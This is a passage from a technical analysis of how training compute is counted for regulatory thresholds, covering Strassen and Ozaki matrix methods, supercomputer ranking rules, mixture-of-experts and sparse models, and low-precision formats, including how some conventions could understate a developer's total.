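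In the time column, by contrast, those same three rows make up 39% of the total. For the matrix products, the column assumes a GPU like the ones that trained Beam, running at its peak rate of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s. For the other steps, it gives the time needed to read the numbers from main memory and write the results back at 8 terabytes per second, which *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives as the speed of NVIDIA's B300. These are idealised figures for separate kernels, and fused kernels avoid much of the memory traffic. But they show how steps that add very little to a FLOP total can lower MFU, in this case to 61% even if the matrix products ran at full speed.

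The conventions matter more for small models, because non-matrix work makes up a larger share of their computation. The work in matrix products grows with the square of a model's width, while the work in most other steps grows only in proportion to it. At a width of 64, GELU, normalisation and the skip additions would add 2.6% to the FLOP of the weight matrices.

The convention also affects FLOP totals for models with very many small experts. Kladny and colleagues' models have up to about a million experts and use 128 of them on each token. If a program fetches the chosen experts' weights separately for every token, Kladny and colleagues' rules assign one FLOP to fetching each weight and two to using it, so fetching adds 50% to the experts' total. Under Hoover and colleagues' rules, fetching adds no FLOPs.

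CRAM, the puzzle solver that Hoover and colleagues developed, does almost no matrix work. It fills in a Sudoku grid at random and then changes one cell at a time, guided by a score that falls as the grid gets closer to a valid solution. After each change, it updates the affected cells' scores. It chooses the next change using comparisons and random numbers, which Hoover and colleagues count as zero FLOP. They report that CRAM needs at least 282 times fewer FLOP than rival models of equal accuracy. Their counting rules favour CRAM, but not by enough to explain the result, because the gap would close only if CRAM performed about 281 uncounted operations for each counted one and its rivals performed none. Counting only matrix products, convolutions and attention, as Chen and colleagues do, would probably reduce CRAM's total to almost nothing.

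A partial count can also distort the design of a model. In the benchmark from Chen and colleagues, the agents start from a model that takes 239 million FLOP per training token, and the best result is 52 million. An agent can lower this number by making the model more efficient, or by replacing matrix products with steps that the count leaves out. Uncounted steps still take time, so the benchmark limits this substitution somewhat by requiring the model to reach a set quality within ten minutes of training, but a legal threshold has no such time limit.

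### Strassen's method

So far, the operations have been the same and only the counting has differed. It is also possible to reach the same result with different operations. In 1969, the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two matrices with fewer multiplications than the row-by-column method. Divide each matrix into four blocks:

```
A = | A11  A12 |      B = | B11  B12 |      C = AB = | C11  C12 |
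    | A21  A22 |          | B21  B22 |               | C21  C22 |
```

The usual method multiplies eight pairs of blocks. Strassen's needs seven:

```
M1 = (A11 + A22)(B11 + B22)      C11 = M1 + M4 - M5 + M7
M2 = (A21 + A22) B11             C12 = M3 + M5
M3 = A11 (B12 - B22)             C21 = M2 + M4
M4 = A22 (B21 - B11)             C22 = M1 - M2 + M3 + M6
M5 = (A11 + A12) B22
M6 = (A21 - A11)(B11 + B12)
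M7 = (A12 - A22)(B21 + B22)
```

Take a matrix A with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and a matrix B with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The seven products in Strassen's algorithm are 65, 35, −2, 8, 24, 22 and −30. The top-left entry of AB is then 65 + 8 − 24 − 30 = 19, the same as 1×5 + 2×7.

With single numbers as blocks, the method is a bad bargain. It takes 7 multiplications and 18 additions or subtractions, 25 FLOP in all, compared with 12 for the usual method. With large blocks, it saves work because adding two blocks is far cheaper than multiplying them. For matrices of n by n numbers, the usual method takes 2n³ FLOP. One level of Strassen's takes seven products of half the size and 18 block additions:

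7 × 2(n/2)³ + 18(n/2)² = 1.75n³ + 4.5n².

For n = 4,096, this is 12.4% less than 2n³. Applying the method again to the seven smaller products would save more.

Engineers seldom use Strassen's method in training, because the extra additions mostly move data and the rounding errors grow. If a developer used one level of it for every matrix product and saved about an eighth of the operations, a run calculated as 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP by 6PD would execute only about 9.6 × 10^24. The number of useful operations therefore depends on the algorithm and isn't a fixed minimum.

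### The Ozaki scheme

The Ozaki scheme, by contrast, replaces one matrix product with dozens. Scientists who simulate climate or materials usually need FP64, a 64-bit format with 53 significant bits, but chip makers now devote most of their circuits to the short formats that AI uses. Matsuoka reports that FP64 speed fell from about 40 trillion FLOP/s on NVIDIA's B200 to about 1.2 trillion on the B300, which reaches 5,000 trillion in FP8. Katsuhisa Ozaki and colleagues published the original method in 2012, and later researchers adapted it to run 64-bit products on the faster short-format circuits. NVIDIA added this kind of emulation to its cuBLAS library in October 2025.

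The principle is the same as in long multiplication. A circuit that could multiply only single digits could still calculate 47 × 68 by slicing both numbers into tens and units, multiplying every slice of one by every slice of the other, and adding the results with the right number of zeros: 2,400 + 320 + 420 + 56 = 3,196. Because each number has two slices, this takes four multiplications.

Mukunoki (2025), in *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic*, describes the procedure for matrices:

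1. Find the largest number in each row of the first matrix and each column of the second. Use it to decide which leading bits of the other numbers in that row or column go into the first slice. Subtract the slice and repeat with what remains until nothing is left.
2. Multiply every slice of the first matrix by every slice of the second on the tensor cores. The slices are short enough for the tensor cores to add up the results without rounding.
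3. Scale each partial result by the right power of two and add them all up in 64-bit arithmetic.

If both matrices have s slices, step 2 takes s² matrix products. In FP8, a slice holds just under five bits, so 53 bits need at least 11 slices and 121 products. An INT8 slice can hold seven bits, so eight slices and 64 products are enough. Using the eighth bit as well could reduce this to seven slices and 49 products. Rows that mix very large and very small numbers need more slices.

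The number of slices can also depend on the size of the matrices. Longer sums leave less room in the 32-bit format that collects them, so the slices have to be shorter and more are needed. With FP16, a 16-bit format, Mukunoki gives 25 products when each entry of the result is a sum of 8 terms, 64 for 4,096 terms and 196 for 131,072.

A newer version, Ozaki scheme II, replaces the slices with remainders. For example, 8 is the only whole number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. A set of remainders can identify a much larger number in the same way, and the GPU can multiply the remainders for each divisor separately. The number of products then grows in proportion to the number of divisors instead of with the square of the number of slices. *Ozaki 2.5* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives 37 FP8 products for 12 divisors.

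Hayashi, Hoshino and colleagues (2026), in *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores*, adapted both versions of the Ozaki scheme to FP4. The original version then takes 225 products and the newer one 75. Karatsuba's method, which like Strassen's uses fewer multiplications but more additions, could cut the 75 to 68, but they decided against it because it didn't make their kernels faster.

This table compares the methods for one product of two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, leaving out the work of slicing and recombining.

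| Method | Matrix products | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| FP64, one level of Strassen | 7 of half the size | 1.2 × 10^11 |
| FP64, usual method | 1 | 1.4 × 10^11 |
| Ozaki scheme II in FP8 | 37 | 5.1 × 10^12 |
| Ozaki scheme in FP16 | 64 | 8.8 × 10^12 |
| Ozaki scheme II in FP4 | 75 | 1.0 × 10^13 |
| Ozaki scheme in FP8 | 121 | 1.7 × 10^13 |
| Ozaki scheme in FP4 | 225 | 3.1 × 10^13 |

The highest count is about 260 times the lowest. Mukunoki found comparable accuracy, with errors no larger than those of ordinary FP64 arithmetic. Matsuoka cautions that the accuracy proof for Ozaki scheme II assumes inputs are rounded to the nearest value, but the existing FP8 implementation cuts off the extra digits.

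Most of the work left out of the table is not floating-point. In Matsuoka's model, converting one input number takes 16 integer instructions per divisor, or 192 for 12 divisors. He calculates that these conversions would limit large products on Rubin, NVIDIA's next generation of GPUs, to about half the speed its FP8 circuits would otherwise allow, but he has not yet measured this.

Language models mostly train in 16 bits or fewer, so they don't need 64-bit products, but the same trick works with shorter formats. Hayashi and colleagues show that nine FP4 matrix products can exactly reproduce one INT8 matrix product. Since INT8 arithmetic isn't floating-point, a strict count of floating-point operations would be zero for the INT8 product and nine full matrix products for the FP4 version.

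### How supercomputer rankings count

If supercomputer rankings counted executed operations, a machine could move up by choosing a method that needs more of them. The TOP500 list avoids this by crediting a fixed number of operations for a fixed task. Its benchmark, High Performance Linpack (HPL), solves n linear equations with n unknowns. Eliminating the first unknown changes about n² numbers with one multiply-add each, which takes 2n² FLOP. The next elimination takes about 2(n − 1)², and so on. The sum is roughly

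2n³/3.

The speed in the ranking is this number, plus some smaller terms, divided by the running time. The credit depends only on n.

Mukunoki reports speeds in the same way. He counts each product of two m by m matrices as 2m³ FLOP, however many operations the tensor cores executed. His test GPU, an RTX 5060 Ti, has a peak of 94.7 trillion FLOP/s in FP8. Dividing this by 121 gives at most 0.78 trillion FLOP/s of emulated FP64, about twice the chip's native 0.37 trillion. A scientist can use this comparison to estimate how soon a simulation will finish, but not to work out how many operations the chip executed.

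The same ratio applies to a whole supercomputer. Matsuoka projects that 10,000 Rubin GPUs could run large HPL-style matrix products at about 1.9 × 10^18 FLOP/s with emulation. At 37 FP8 products for each FP64 product credited, the chips would be executing about 7 × 10^19 FP8 operations per second. NVIDIA's specifications for Rubin list native and emulated FP64 separately, at about 33 trillion FLOP/s for native arithmetic and about 200 trillion for emulated matrix products.

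A fixed formula for counting operations doesn't settle which methods to allow. It would count multiplications that a run using Strassen's method had skipped, and it would leave out the extra products in a run that used the Ozaki scheme. A ranking needs a separate rule, based on fairness and accuracy, for whether to accept such runs.

6PD has the same strengths and limits. It gives the same total whether a developer multiplies matrices in the usual way, with Strassen's method or with slices, because it doesn't describe what the machine did. That is mostly an advantage for a threshold meant to track what a model can do. The hardware-based method lacks this advantage. If a developer emulated a longer format with 37 FP8 products, an estimate from chip-hours and the FP8 peak rate would include all 37, while 6PD would include one.

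HPL can use a single formula because every machine solves the same kind of problem. AI developers keep changing their architectures, and each new one needs its own formula. If a design like CRAM did most of its computation outside matrix products, developers using a formula written for transformers could all get the same total and still miss most of the computation.

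## Sparse models and multiplications by zero

Sparsity is the most common reason a model needs its own formula. In a dense model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. In a sparse model, many parameters are zero or sit idle for a given token. Sparsity takes three main forms:

- In a mixture-of-experts model, the GPU runs only a few of the subnetworks, or experts, on each token and skips the rest.
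- In the 2:4 pattern, two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, and NVIDIA's tensor cores can skip them.
- In unstructured sparsity, the zeros can be anywhere in a matrix. GPUs usually store them like any other number and multiply by them.

Each form also has a dense-equivalent count, the number of operations the computation would have taken if the chip had not skipped any.

### Mixture-of-experts models

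The experts usually replace the feed-forward block of a layer. A small matrix called the router is used to compute a score for each token and expert. The program sends each token to the few experts with the highest scores and adds their outputs, weighted by those scores. Different tokens go to different experts, so training updates all the experts even though each token uses only a few.

The total parameters are all the parameters the developer has to store. The active parameters are those used to process one token: the attention matrices, the output matrix, the router and the chosen experts. Only the active parameters require 6 FLOP each per token in training, so P in 6PD is the number of active parameters.

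DeepSeek-V3, for example, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them on each token. Most of its layers process each token with eight experts chosen from 256, plus one expert that processes every token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens.

| Parameters in the formula | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) | 3.3 × 10^24 |
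| Total | 6 × (671 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) | 6.0 × 10^25 |

The first result is a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and the second is six times the threshold. The second is a dense-equivalent count, and DeepSeek's chips could not have done that much arithmetic in the less than two months that DeepSeek reports for pretraining. Erben and colleagues mention that the company used a cluster of 2,048 H800 GPUs. An H800 has the same 16-bit peak as an H100, 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Running continuously at that speed, the cluster would have needed 340 days for 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, or 170 days at the doubled speed of FP8, the format DeepSeek used for much of the run. The smaller total would take 47 days at 40% of the 16-bit peak, which is consistent with the reported time.

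The European Commission's guidelines define P as the total number of parameters, but they offer that formula only for dense models, where total and active parameters are the same. A developer who missed this restriction could count all of a sparse model's parameters and report the larger figure. Erben and colleagues say explicitly that only the activated experts count.

One argument for the larger number is that a mixture-of-experts model usually performs better than a dense model with the same number of active parameters, because it can store more of what it has learned. A count of 3.3 × 10^24 therefore makes DeepSeek-V3 look weaker than it is. But the same is true of any model whose developer has found a more efficient way to train, and a threshold on operations isn't adjusted for better data or optimisers either.

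### Padding and dropped tokens

The active-parameter formula assumes that each token is processed by exactly the planned number of experts and that the GPU does no other work. Some training programs don't meet these assumptions because GPUs handle arrays most easily when their sizes are known in advance. These programs give every expert the same fixed number of places, called its capacity, and fill empty places with zeros. When too many tokens are assigned to the same expert, the program drops the surplus tokens, which skip that expert and continue to the next step unchanged.

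If a layer has eight experts and each token should visit two, a batch of 4,096 tokens makes 8,192 visits, or 1,024 per expert on average. The developer allows 25% extra, so each expert has 1,280 places. If the router assigns 1,800 tokens to the most popular expert, 1,500 to the next, and fewer than 1,280 to each of the other six, the program drops 520 + 220 = 740 visits.

| Count | Visits | Difference from the formula |
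|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | 8,192 | |
| Executed, including empty places | 10,240 | +25% |
| Useful, without dropped visits | 7,452 | −9% |

These differences apply only to the experts, so the effect on a whole model is smaller. Newer kernels can also give each expert as many places as it needs, and DeepSeek says it dropped no tokens in training DeepSeek-V3. Some padding still remains. A kernel that works in tiles of 128 rows computes 256 rows for an expert with 200 tokens, 28% more than necessary, and this adds up in a model with hundreds of small experts.

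Erben and colleagues write that the hardware-based method naturally accounts for mixture-of-experts models. It leaves out skipped experts because they take no GPU time. Empty places do take GPU time, so the estimate includes them unless the utilisation figure is an MFU, which excludes them.

### Experts built from existing models

A developer can also assemble a mixture-of-experts model from models it has already trained. Erben and colleagues ask whether combining ten models of 10^25 FLOP each should count as training one model of 10^26 FLOP. They recommend counting only the largest of the ten, arguing that the combination draws on existing abilities and doesn't necessarily create new ones. They acknowledge that a developer could hide computation this way, but they see no evidence that this would become common.

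They give the opposite advice for model merging, where a developer averages the parameters of several models into one. In that case, they would add up the computation of all the models, counting any shared starting point once. Ten separately trained models of 9 × 10^24 FLOP each would therefore count as 9 × 10^24 FLOP if combined as experts in a mixture, which is below the EU threshold, but as 9 × 10^25 FLOP if averaged, which is far above it. This is hard to defend, because the mixture keeps all ten sets of parameters while the average has only one. Adding up the computation in both cases would be more consistent.

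### The 2:4 pattern and the doubled peak rate

With the 2:4 pattern, the zeros are inside the matrices that the GPU multiplies. Since the Ampere generation of 2020, NVIDIA's tensor cores have been able to skip them if at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. For example, four weights (3, 0, 0, 2) and four inputs (5, 1, 4, 6) give

3×5 + 0×1 + 0×4 + 2×6 = 27.

An ordinary tensor core performs four multiply-adds, or 8 FLOP. For the sparse version, the GPU stores only the weights 3 and 2, with their positions. The tensor core uses the positions to select the inputs 5 and 6, then performs two multiply-adds, or 4 FLOP. The regular pattern makes this practical because every group of four requires the same amount of work.

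A tensor core can therefore finish a sparse product in half the time. NVIDIA's H100 data sheet lists this as a doubling of speed, from 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s in BF16 without sparsity to 1,979 × 10^12 with it. The higher figure is a dense-equivalent rate. It includes all 8 FLOP in the example, although the circuits execute only 4, and they do no more arithmetic per second than in dense mode.

Copying the larger number for an ordinary dense run doubles the estimate. For Model H in the Commission's guidelines, the result would be 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 6.6 × 10^23.

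### Which products can skip the zeros

Zeros in the weights don't help equally with all three matrix products of a training step. A tensor core can use the zeros only if they follow the pattern along the dimension it sums over.

- The forward product, XW, adds up along the columns of W. If the columns follow the 2:4 pattern, the GPU can skip half the work.
- The product that passes the error back to the layer before, G times W turned on its side, adds up along the rows of W. The GPU can skip half of this work only if the rows follow the pattern too. Researchers call an arrangement that works in both directions transposable.
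- The product that gives the correction for the weights, X turned on its side times G, doesn't contain W at all. It stays dense unless the program also forces zeros into X or G.

With a pattern in one direction only, the computation in a training step falls to (0.5 + 1 + 1)/3, or 83% of the dense amount. A transposable pattern lowers it to 67%. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Weight and Channel Sparsification with Enhanced Saliency*, give 0.83 as the relative computation for several 2:4 training methods. They don't explain the figure, but it matches the result for one sparse product out of three. Researchers are still working on the backward pass. Sui, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026), in *BARTER*, cite optimised forward and backward 2:4 kernels for transformers, as well as a method from this year that moves the zeros while keeping the pattern transposable.

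### Do the two methods agree?

Erben and colleagues advise developers who estimate training compute with the parameter formula to count only non-zero parameters. For the hardware-based method, they write that fine-grained sparsity "needs to substitute the according peak FLOP performance". They don't say which rate that is, but a reader with a data sheet would probably take it to be the one marked "with sparsity".

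We can test this with a model that has 10 billion weights, half of them zero in the 2:4 pattern, and is trained on 10 trillion tokens. We assume that the H100s always run at 40% of their peak speed for the type of matrix multiplication, dense or sparse. FLOP figures in the table are in units of 10^23.

| | Forward product sparse | Both products with W sparse | All three sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
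| GPU-hours | 351,000 | 281,000 | 211,000 |
| Parameter formula, non-zero weights | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Executed operations | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Hardware method, ordinary peak | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Hardware method, sparse peak | 10.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Dense-equivalent count | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

If the developer uses the sparse peak rate, the hardware estimate is at least twice the parameter estimate, and 3.3 times as high in the first column, which is the easiest case to achieve in practice. In that column it even exceeds the dense-equivalent count, because it applies the sparse rate to the two dense products. If the developer uses the ordinary peak rate, the hardware estimate equals the number of operations executed in every column. That number matches the parameter formula only when all three products are sparse.

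The choice of peak rate would not matter if the developer had measured U against the same rate. In C = N × L × H × U, U is the achieved speed divided by the peak, so H cancels out and the total depends on which operations the developer counted in the achieved speed. In the last column, a developer who counted non-zero operations and divided by the sparse peak would get a U of 20% and the correct total. The error appears when the developer assumes a value for U, such as the Commission's 50%. That figure comes from experience with dense training, so the ordinary peak rate is the safer choice.

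The remaining gap in the first column, 3.0 against 5.0, is the difference between useful and executed operations. Half the multiplications in the second product are still by zero, and half the results of the third are corrections for weights that will stay at zero. The tensor core can't skip this work, even though training doesn't need it.

### Zeros in ordinary arrays

Unstructured sparsity widens this gap. Researchers who study it typically keep each weight matrix at full size and multiply it by a mask that sets the unwanted weights to zero. Sui and colleagues point out that the matrices keep their dimensions, so the GPU's standard dense kernels still process them in full.

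Take a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, 90% of them zero, and 1,000 tokens:

| Count | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | 6 × 1.68 million × 1,000 | 1.0 × 10^10 |
| Executed | 6 × 16.8 million × 1,000 | 1.0 × 10^11 |

The executed count is ten times the useful count. It is also slightly higher than the count for a dense matrix, because applying the mask takes another 16.8 million multiplications. The theoretical count could be the higher or the lower number, depending on whether P includes the zeros. Research papers normally exclude the zeros and report the lower number.

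*AC/DC on a Budget* (Nittala, Gadhikar and colleagues, 2026) improves AC/DC, a method that alternates between training all the weights of a network and training only the largest ones. The new version replaces most of the dense phases with phases that train about 31% of the weights. On ResNet50, a standard image-recognition network, with 95% of the weights set to zero at the end, it nearly matched AC/DC's accuracy (73.1%) with 54% fewer theoretical FLOP. The reported total for the whole run is 7.6 × 10^17 FLOP, 24% of dense training. But the researchers used full-size arrays with masks, so their GPUs would have executed about as many operations as in dense training, some 3.1 × 10^18 FLOP, or four times the reported figure. They state that they have not demonstrated any gain in speed.

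The gap is even larger in *Sparse Training of Neural Networks based on Multilevel Mirror Descent* (Lunk, Scott and Bungert, 2026). Their method updates only the non-zero weights for 99 steps, then allows all the weights to change for one. They calculate that it takes 6% of the FLOP of standard training. In PyTorch, however, it ran slightly slower than standard training, because PyTorch still calculated the corrections for every weight. They then repeated a short run on a laptop processor with SparseProp, a software library designed to skip zeros. It took 49% less time than the PyTorch version, which is still only part of the theoretical saving.

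GPUs handle scattered zeros poorly because finding the non-zero weights takes time and breaks up the regular blocks that tensor cores need. *An Efficient Training Algorithm for Models with Block-wise Sparsity* (Zhu, Zuo and Khalili, 2025) states that such zeros speed up a trained model only when they make up more than 95% of the weights, but this claim relies on studies from 2016 and 2018.

Sui and colleagues avoid the problem by removing whole attention heads and whole channels of the feed-forward blocks. This leaves smaller matrices, which an ordinary dense kernel can multiply. In parts of training they timed on an NVIDIA L40 GPU, their method ran up to 6.29 times as fast as methods that keep full-size arrays. With this kind of sparsity, the theoretical, executed and useful counts are nearly equal, because there are no zeros left to multiply.

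### How sparse-training papers count

Even the theoretical totals in this research depend on what each team counts. Many methods change the number of non-zero weights during training, so a count based on the finished model can be too low.

GraNet, a method from 2021, is an example that Sun and colleagues corrected. Its final ResNet50 needs 3.0 billion FLOP to process one image in the forward pass, compared with 8.2 billion for the dense network. But training starts from a denser version that needs 5.8 billion, and prunes it over the first 30 epochs (passes through the training data). The published training total left out this denser phase. Sun and colleagues assigned it the mean of the two values, (5.8 + 3.0)/2 = 4.4 billion, and kept 3.0 billion for the other 70 epochs:

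(30 × 4.4 + 70 × 3.0)/100 = 3.42 billion.

This raises GraNet's training compute by 14%, from 37% of dense training to 42%. The simple mean assumes compute per step fell at a steady rate. If most of the pruning happened early, the true figure would be a little lower.

The correction affects the comparison with Sun and colleagues' own method, which they put at 37%, the same as GraNet's uncorrected figure. That 37% seems too low, however. For the first three quarters of training, their method spends a third of its steps freezing the active weights and training all the others to find out which should be reactivated. They count each of these steps as one dense forward product and two sparse backward ones. But both backward products should be nearly dense, because the error has to pass back through all the weights and the large majority of them are being trained. Counted that way, their method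 would use about 47% of the operations of dense training, more than GraNet.

Sun and colleagues also seem to count the two kinds of sparsity differently. For unstructured zeros, they usually assume that all three products shrink. If their 0.83 for the 2:4 pattern reflects a saving in only one product, they count a smaller saving per zero for the 2:4 pattern, which GPUs can exploit, than for unstructured zeros, which GPUs can't.

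A model that ends up sparse can take more FLOP to train than a dense one. DCIL, for example, runs each training step twice, once with all the weights and once with the sparse set. Sun and colleagues estimate that this takes about 1.8 times the FLOP of dense training for a network with 80% zeros. Developers who follow Erben and colleagues' advice to count non-zero parameters therefore need that count for each phase of training, and have to add the FLOP from any steps that used all the weights.

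The stated percentage of zeros can also mislead. Nittala and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, at "80% sparsity", but that figure covers only the 85 million weights in its layers. The output matrix, with about 39 million weights, stayed dense. Because this matrix is multiplied in full for every token, the FLOP in products with weights fall by 55%, not 80%.

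### Should multiplications by zero count?

Suppose a developer trains a large model with masks that keep 90% of its weights at zero throughout, and the chips execute 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Counting only operations on non-zero weights gives 1.2 × 10^24, far below the EU threshold. This is one of the loopholes Casper and colleagues warned about.

Sparsity would be a poor way around a threshold. The developer would run ten times the arithmetic it declared and get a weaker model than the same chips could have produced. In Nittala and colleagues' test, the best sparse GPT-2 reached a perplexity of 21.3 (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better), compared with about 17.3 for a dense version that someone else had trained on the same dataset. The two runs were separate, so the comparison isn't strict, but the difference is large.

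Methods that switch between dense and sparse phases pose a bigger risk, because the dense phases do improve the model. Nittala and colleagues found that weights returning in AC/DC's dense phases received large corrections and often replaced others in the final network. A developer who counted only the non-zero weights of the finished model would leave out computation that contributed to it. An auditor could not detect this from GPU-hours, because a masked product takes as long as a dense one. The auditor would need a record of which weights were active in each phase, and would have to check whether the kernels skipped the inactive weights or multiplied by them.

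## Low-precision and quantised arithmetic

Low precision complicates counting because some operations take much less time and energy than others. The GPU still carries out every operation, whereas with sparse models it is hard to know which ones took place. Quantisation is the conversion of numbers to a shorter format. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports that the company's Blackwell chips multiply FP4 numbers at four to six times their BF16 speed. A counting rule therefore has to specify whether an FP4 multiplication counts the same as a BF16 one.

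### Several formats in one training step

Mixed-precision training uses short formats for most matrix products and longer formats where small errors would build up. NVIDIA's FP4 method handles a weight matrix like this:

1. The GPU converts the weights and inputs to FP4, which can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. It works in blocks of neighbouring numbers and gives each block a scaling factor that turns its largest number into 6.
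2. The tensor cores multiply the FP4 numbers, add up the products within each block, and multiply the block's sum by the scaling factors of the weights and the inputs.
3. They add up the results of all the blocks in FP32, a 32-bit format.
4. After the backward pass, the GPU applies the correction to a master copy of the weights in FP32. The next step starts with a fresh conversion of that copy.

Suppose a block contains the weights 0.12, −0.03, 0.007 and 0.055. The scaling factor is the largest weight divided by 6, which is 0.02. Dividing each weight by 0.02 gives 6, −1.5, 0.35 and 2.75, which round to 6, −1.5, 0.5 and 3. Multiplying these by 0.02 gives 0.12, −0.03, 0.01 and 0.06, so the last two weights have changed.

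The master copy is necessary because a single correction is usually tiny. Even in BF16, the next number above 1 is about 1.008, so a correction of 0.001 to a weight of 1 would round away however many times it was repeated, whereas in FP32 the repeated corrections would add up.

Long sums need extra bits for a similar reason. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 mainly with FP8 matrix products. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that the H800's tensor cores keep only about 14 bits when they add up FP8 products. In a test with sums of 4,096 terms, this limit caused errors of nearly 2%. DeepSeek's kernels therefore move the partial sums to the GPU's ordinary cores after every 128 terms and continue in FP32.

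Some parts of a model stay in BF16 or FP32 throughout training. In DeepSeek-V3 these include the embeddings, the output matrix, the router, normalisation and attention. NVIDIA made similar exceptions when it trained a 12-billion-parameter model in FP4, and also kept 16% of the linear layers (those that multiply by a weight matrix) in BF16. Training failed when NVIDIA converted all the linear layers to FP4.

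These methods also add operations that 6PD leaves out. With one scaling factor per 16 numbers, each block takes 32 FLOP for the multiply-adds and two more for the scaling, an increase of 6%. The increase is under 1% with DeepSeek's blocks of 128. To spread out unusually large values, NVIDIA mixes the numbers in groups of 16 before calculating the weight corrections. This adds about 0.2% for a square matrix as wide as its 12-billion-parameter model.

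### Simulated low precision

Researchers can study a short format such as FP4 without a chip that supports it. They round each number to the nearest value that FP4 could hold, then store the result in BF16 and multiply it on the BF16 circuits. The weights in the example above would become 0.12, −0.03, 0.01 and 0.06, each stored in 16 bits. The rounding affects the model much as real FP4 would, but the multiplications take as long as they would in BF16, and the rounding adds work.

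The finished model doesn't show which of the two methods its developer used. If all operations count equally, the difference doesn't matter. If an operation's weight depends on its number of bits, the rule has to specify whether to count the bits of information in each number or the bits the circuit processed. Otherwise a developer could cut its total to a quarter by rounding BF16 numbers.

Quantising a finished model to make it cheaper to run happens after training, and Erben and colleagues leave it out of the training total.

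### Equal and weighted counting

The Frontier Model Forum recommends counting every numerical operation equally, regardless of precision. It argues that the total number of operations is the main driver of capabilities, but acknowledges that the underlying workload can differ. The European Commission adopted the same rule in paragraph 125 of its guidelines, without giving a reason.

Researchers who want to find the best format for a given budget usually weight operations by length, since equal counting would make a longer format look free. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) uses

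C = (6/16)PDb,

where b is the number of bits. (The paper uses other letters.) At 16 bits this is 6PD, at 8 bits 3PD and at 4 bits 1.5PD. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) adds a constant to the number of bits to cover multiplication by scaling factors. *Where, When, and How Many Bits?* (2026), a theoretical paper, also charges for each operation by its precision.

Other researchers count bit operations, scoring each multiplication as the product of its two inputs' lengths in bits. A simple multiplier circuit, like long multiplication, combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so halving both lengths cuts the work to a quarter. This table applies the three rules to a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, with 16-bit arithmetic as the standard.

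| Format of the matrix products | Equal counting | By bit length | By bit operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^25 | 4.8 × 10^25 |
| BF16 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| FP8 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 6.0 × 10^24 | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| FP4 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 7.5 × 10^23 |

US export controls on AI chips also weight by bit length. Their measure, total processing performance, is

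TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length,

where MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-adds per second, in trillions. The 2 counts each multiply-add as two operations. If a chip supports several formats, the one with the highest result counts, and the doubled rate for sparse matrices does not. The A100 scores 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the line of 4,800 that the Commerce Department drew in October 2023.

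Weighting works well for this purpose because a chip that doubles its speed each time the format's bit width halves gets the same score in every format. The H100 scores about 15,800 in both BF16 and FP8. The scores match less well on newer chips. A GPU like the ones that trained Beam scores 36,000 in BF16 and 54,000 in FP4, which it runs at six times the BF16 speed.

A weighted training total would also follow cost more closely. Erben and colleagues list the link between compute and money as an advantage of thresholds because it directs regulation at the developers with the most resources. Counting all operations equally weakens this link, since a smaller company can afford 10^25 FP4 operations when a new chip makes them several times cheaper. For a threshold meant to track capability, however, the relevant measure is how much a model learns from an FP4 operation compared with a BF16 one.

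### How much a model learns per operation

Several teams have trained the same model on the same data in different number formats and compared the loss, a measure of prediction error. Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026) trained the smallest models discussed here, in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*.

| Model and training data | Comparison | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 16 and 230 billion parameters, about 1 trillion tokens | FP8 with BF16 | under 0.25% |
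| NVIDIA, 12 billion parameters, 10 trillion tokens | FP4 with FP8 | under 1% for most of the run, just over 1.5% at the end |
| NVIDIA, 8 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | FP4 with BF16 | about 1.5% |
| Kim and colleagues, 430 million parameters, 12.8 billion tokens | FP4 with BF16 | 1.1 to 1.7%, depending on the method |

The difference between FP4 and FP8 training was hard to detect on practical tasks. NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, an exam-style test, after training in FP4, and 62.62% after training in FP8. The FP4 version did worse on code, scoring 56.7% compared with 59.5%, but NVIDIA suspects this gap is noise.

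A second NVIDIA experiment helps translate these percentages into operations. NVIDIA trained the 8-billion-parameter model again in MXFP4, an FP4 format with larger blocks and coarser scaling factors. The loss was about 2.5% above BF16 instead of 1.5%, and the model needed 36% more tokens to match the loss of the first FP4 version. If each percentage point requires another 36%, closing the 1.5% gap to BF16 would take about 59% more tokens. An FP4 operation would then be worth roughly 0.63 of a BF16 operation. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates from one model, and NVIDIA kept about 15% of that model in BF16. It suggests that counting all operations equally overstates an FP4 operation by a factor of about 1.6, while weighting by bit length, which counts it as 0.25, understates it by a factor of about 2.5.

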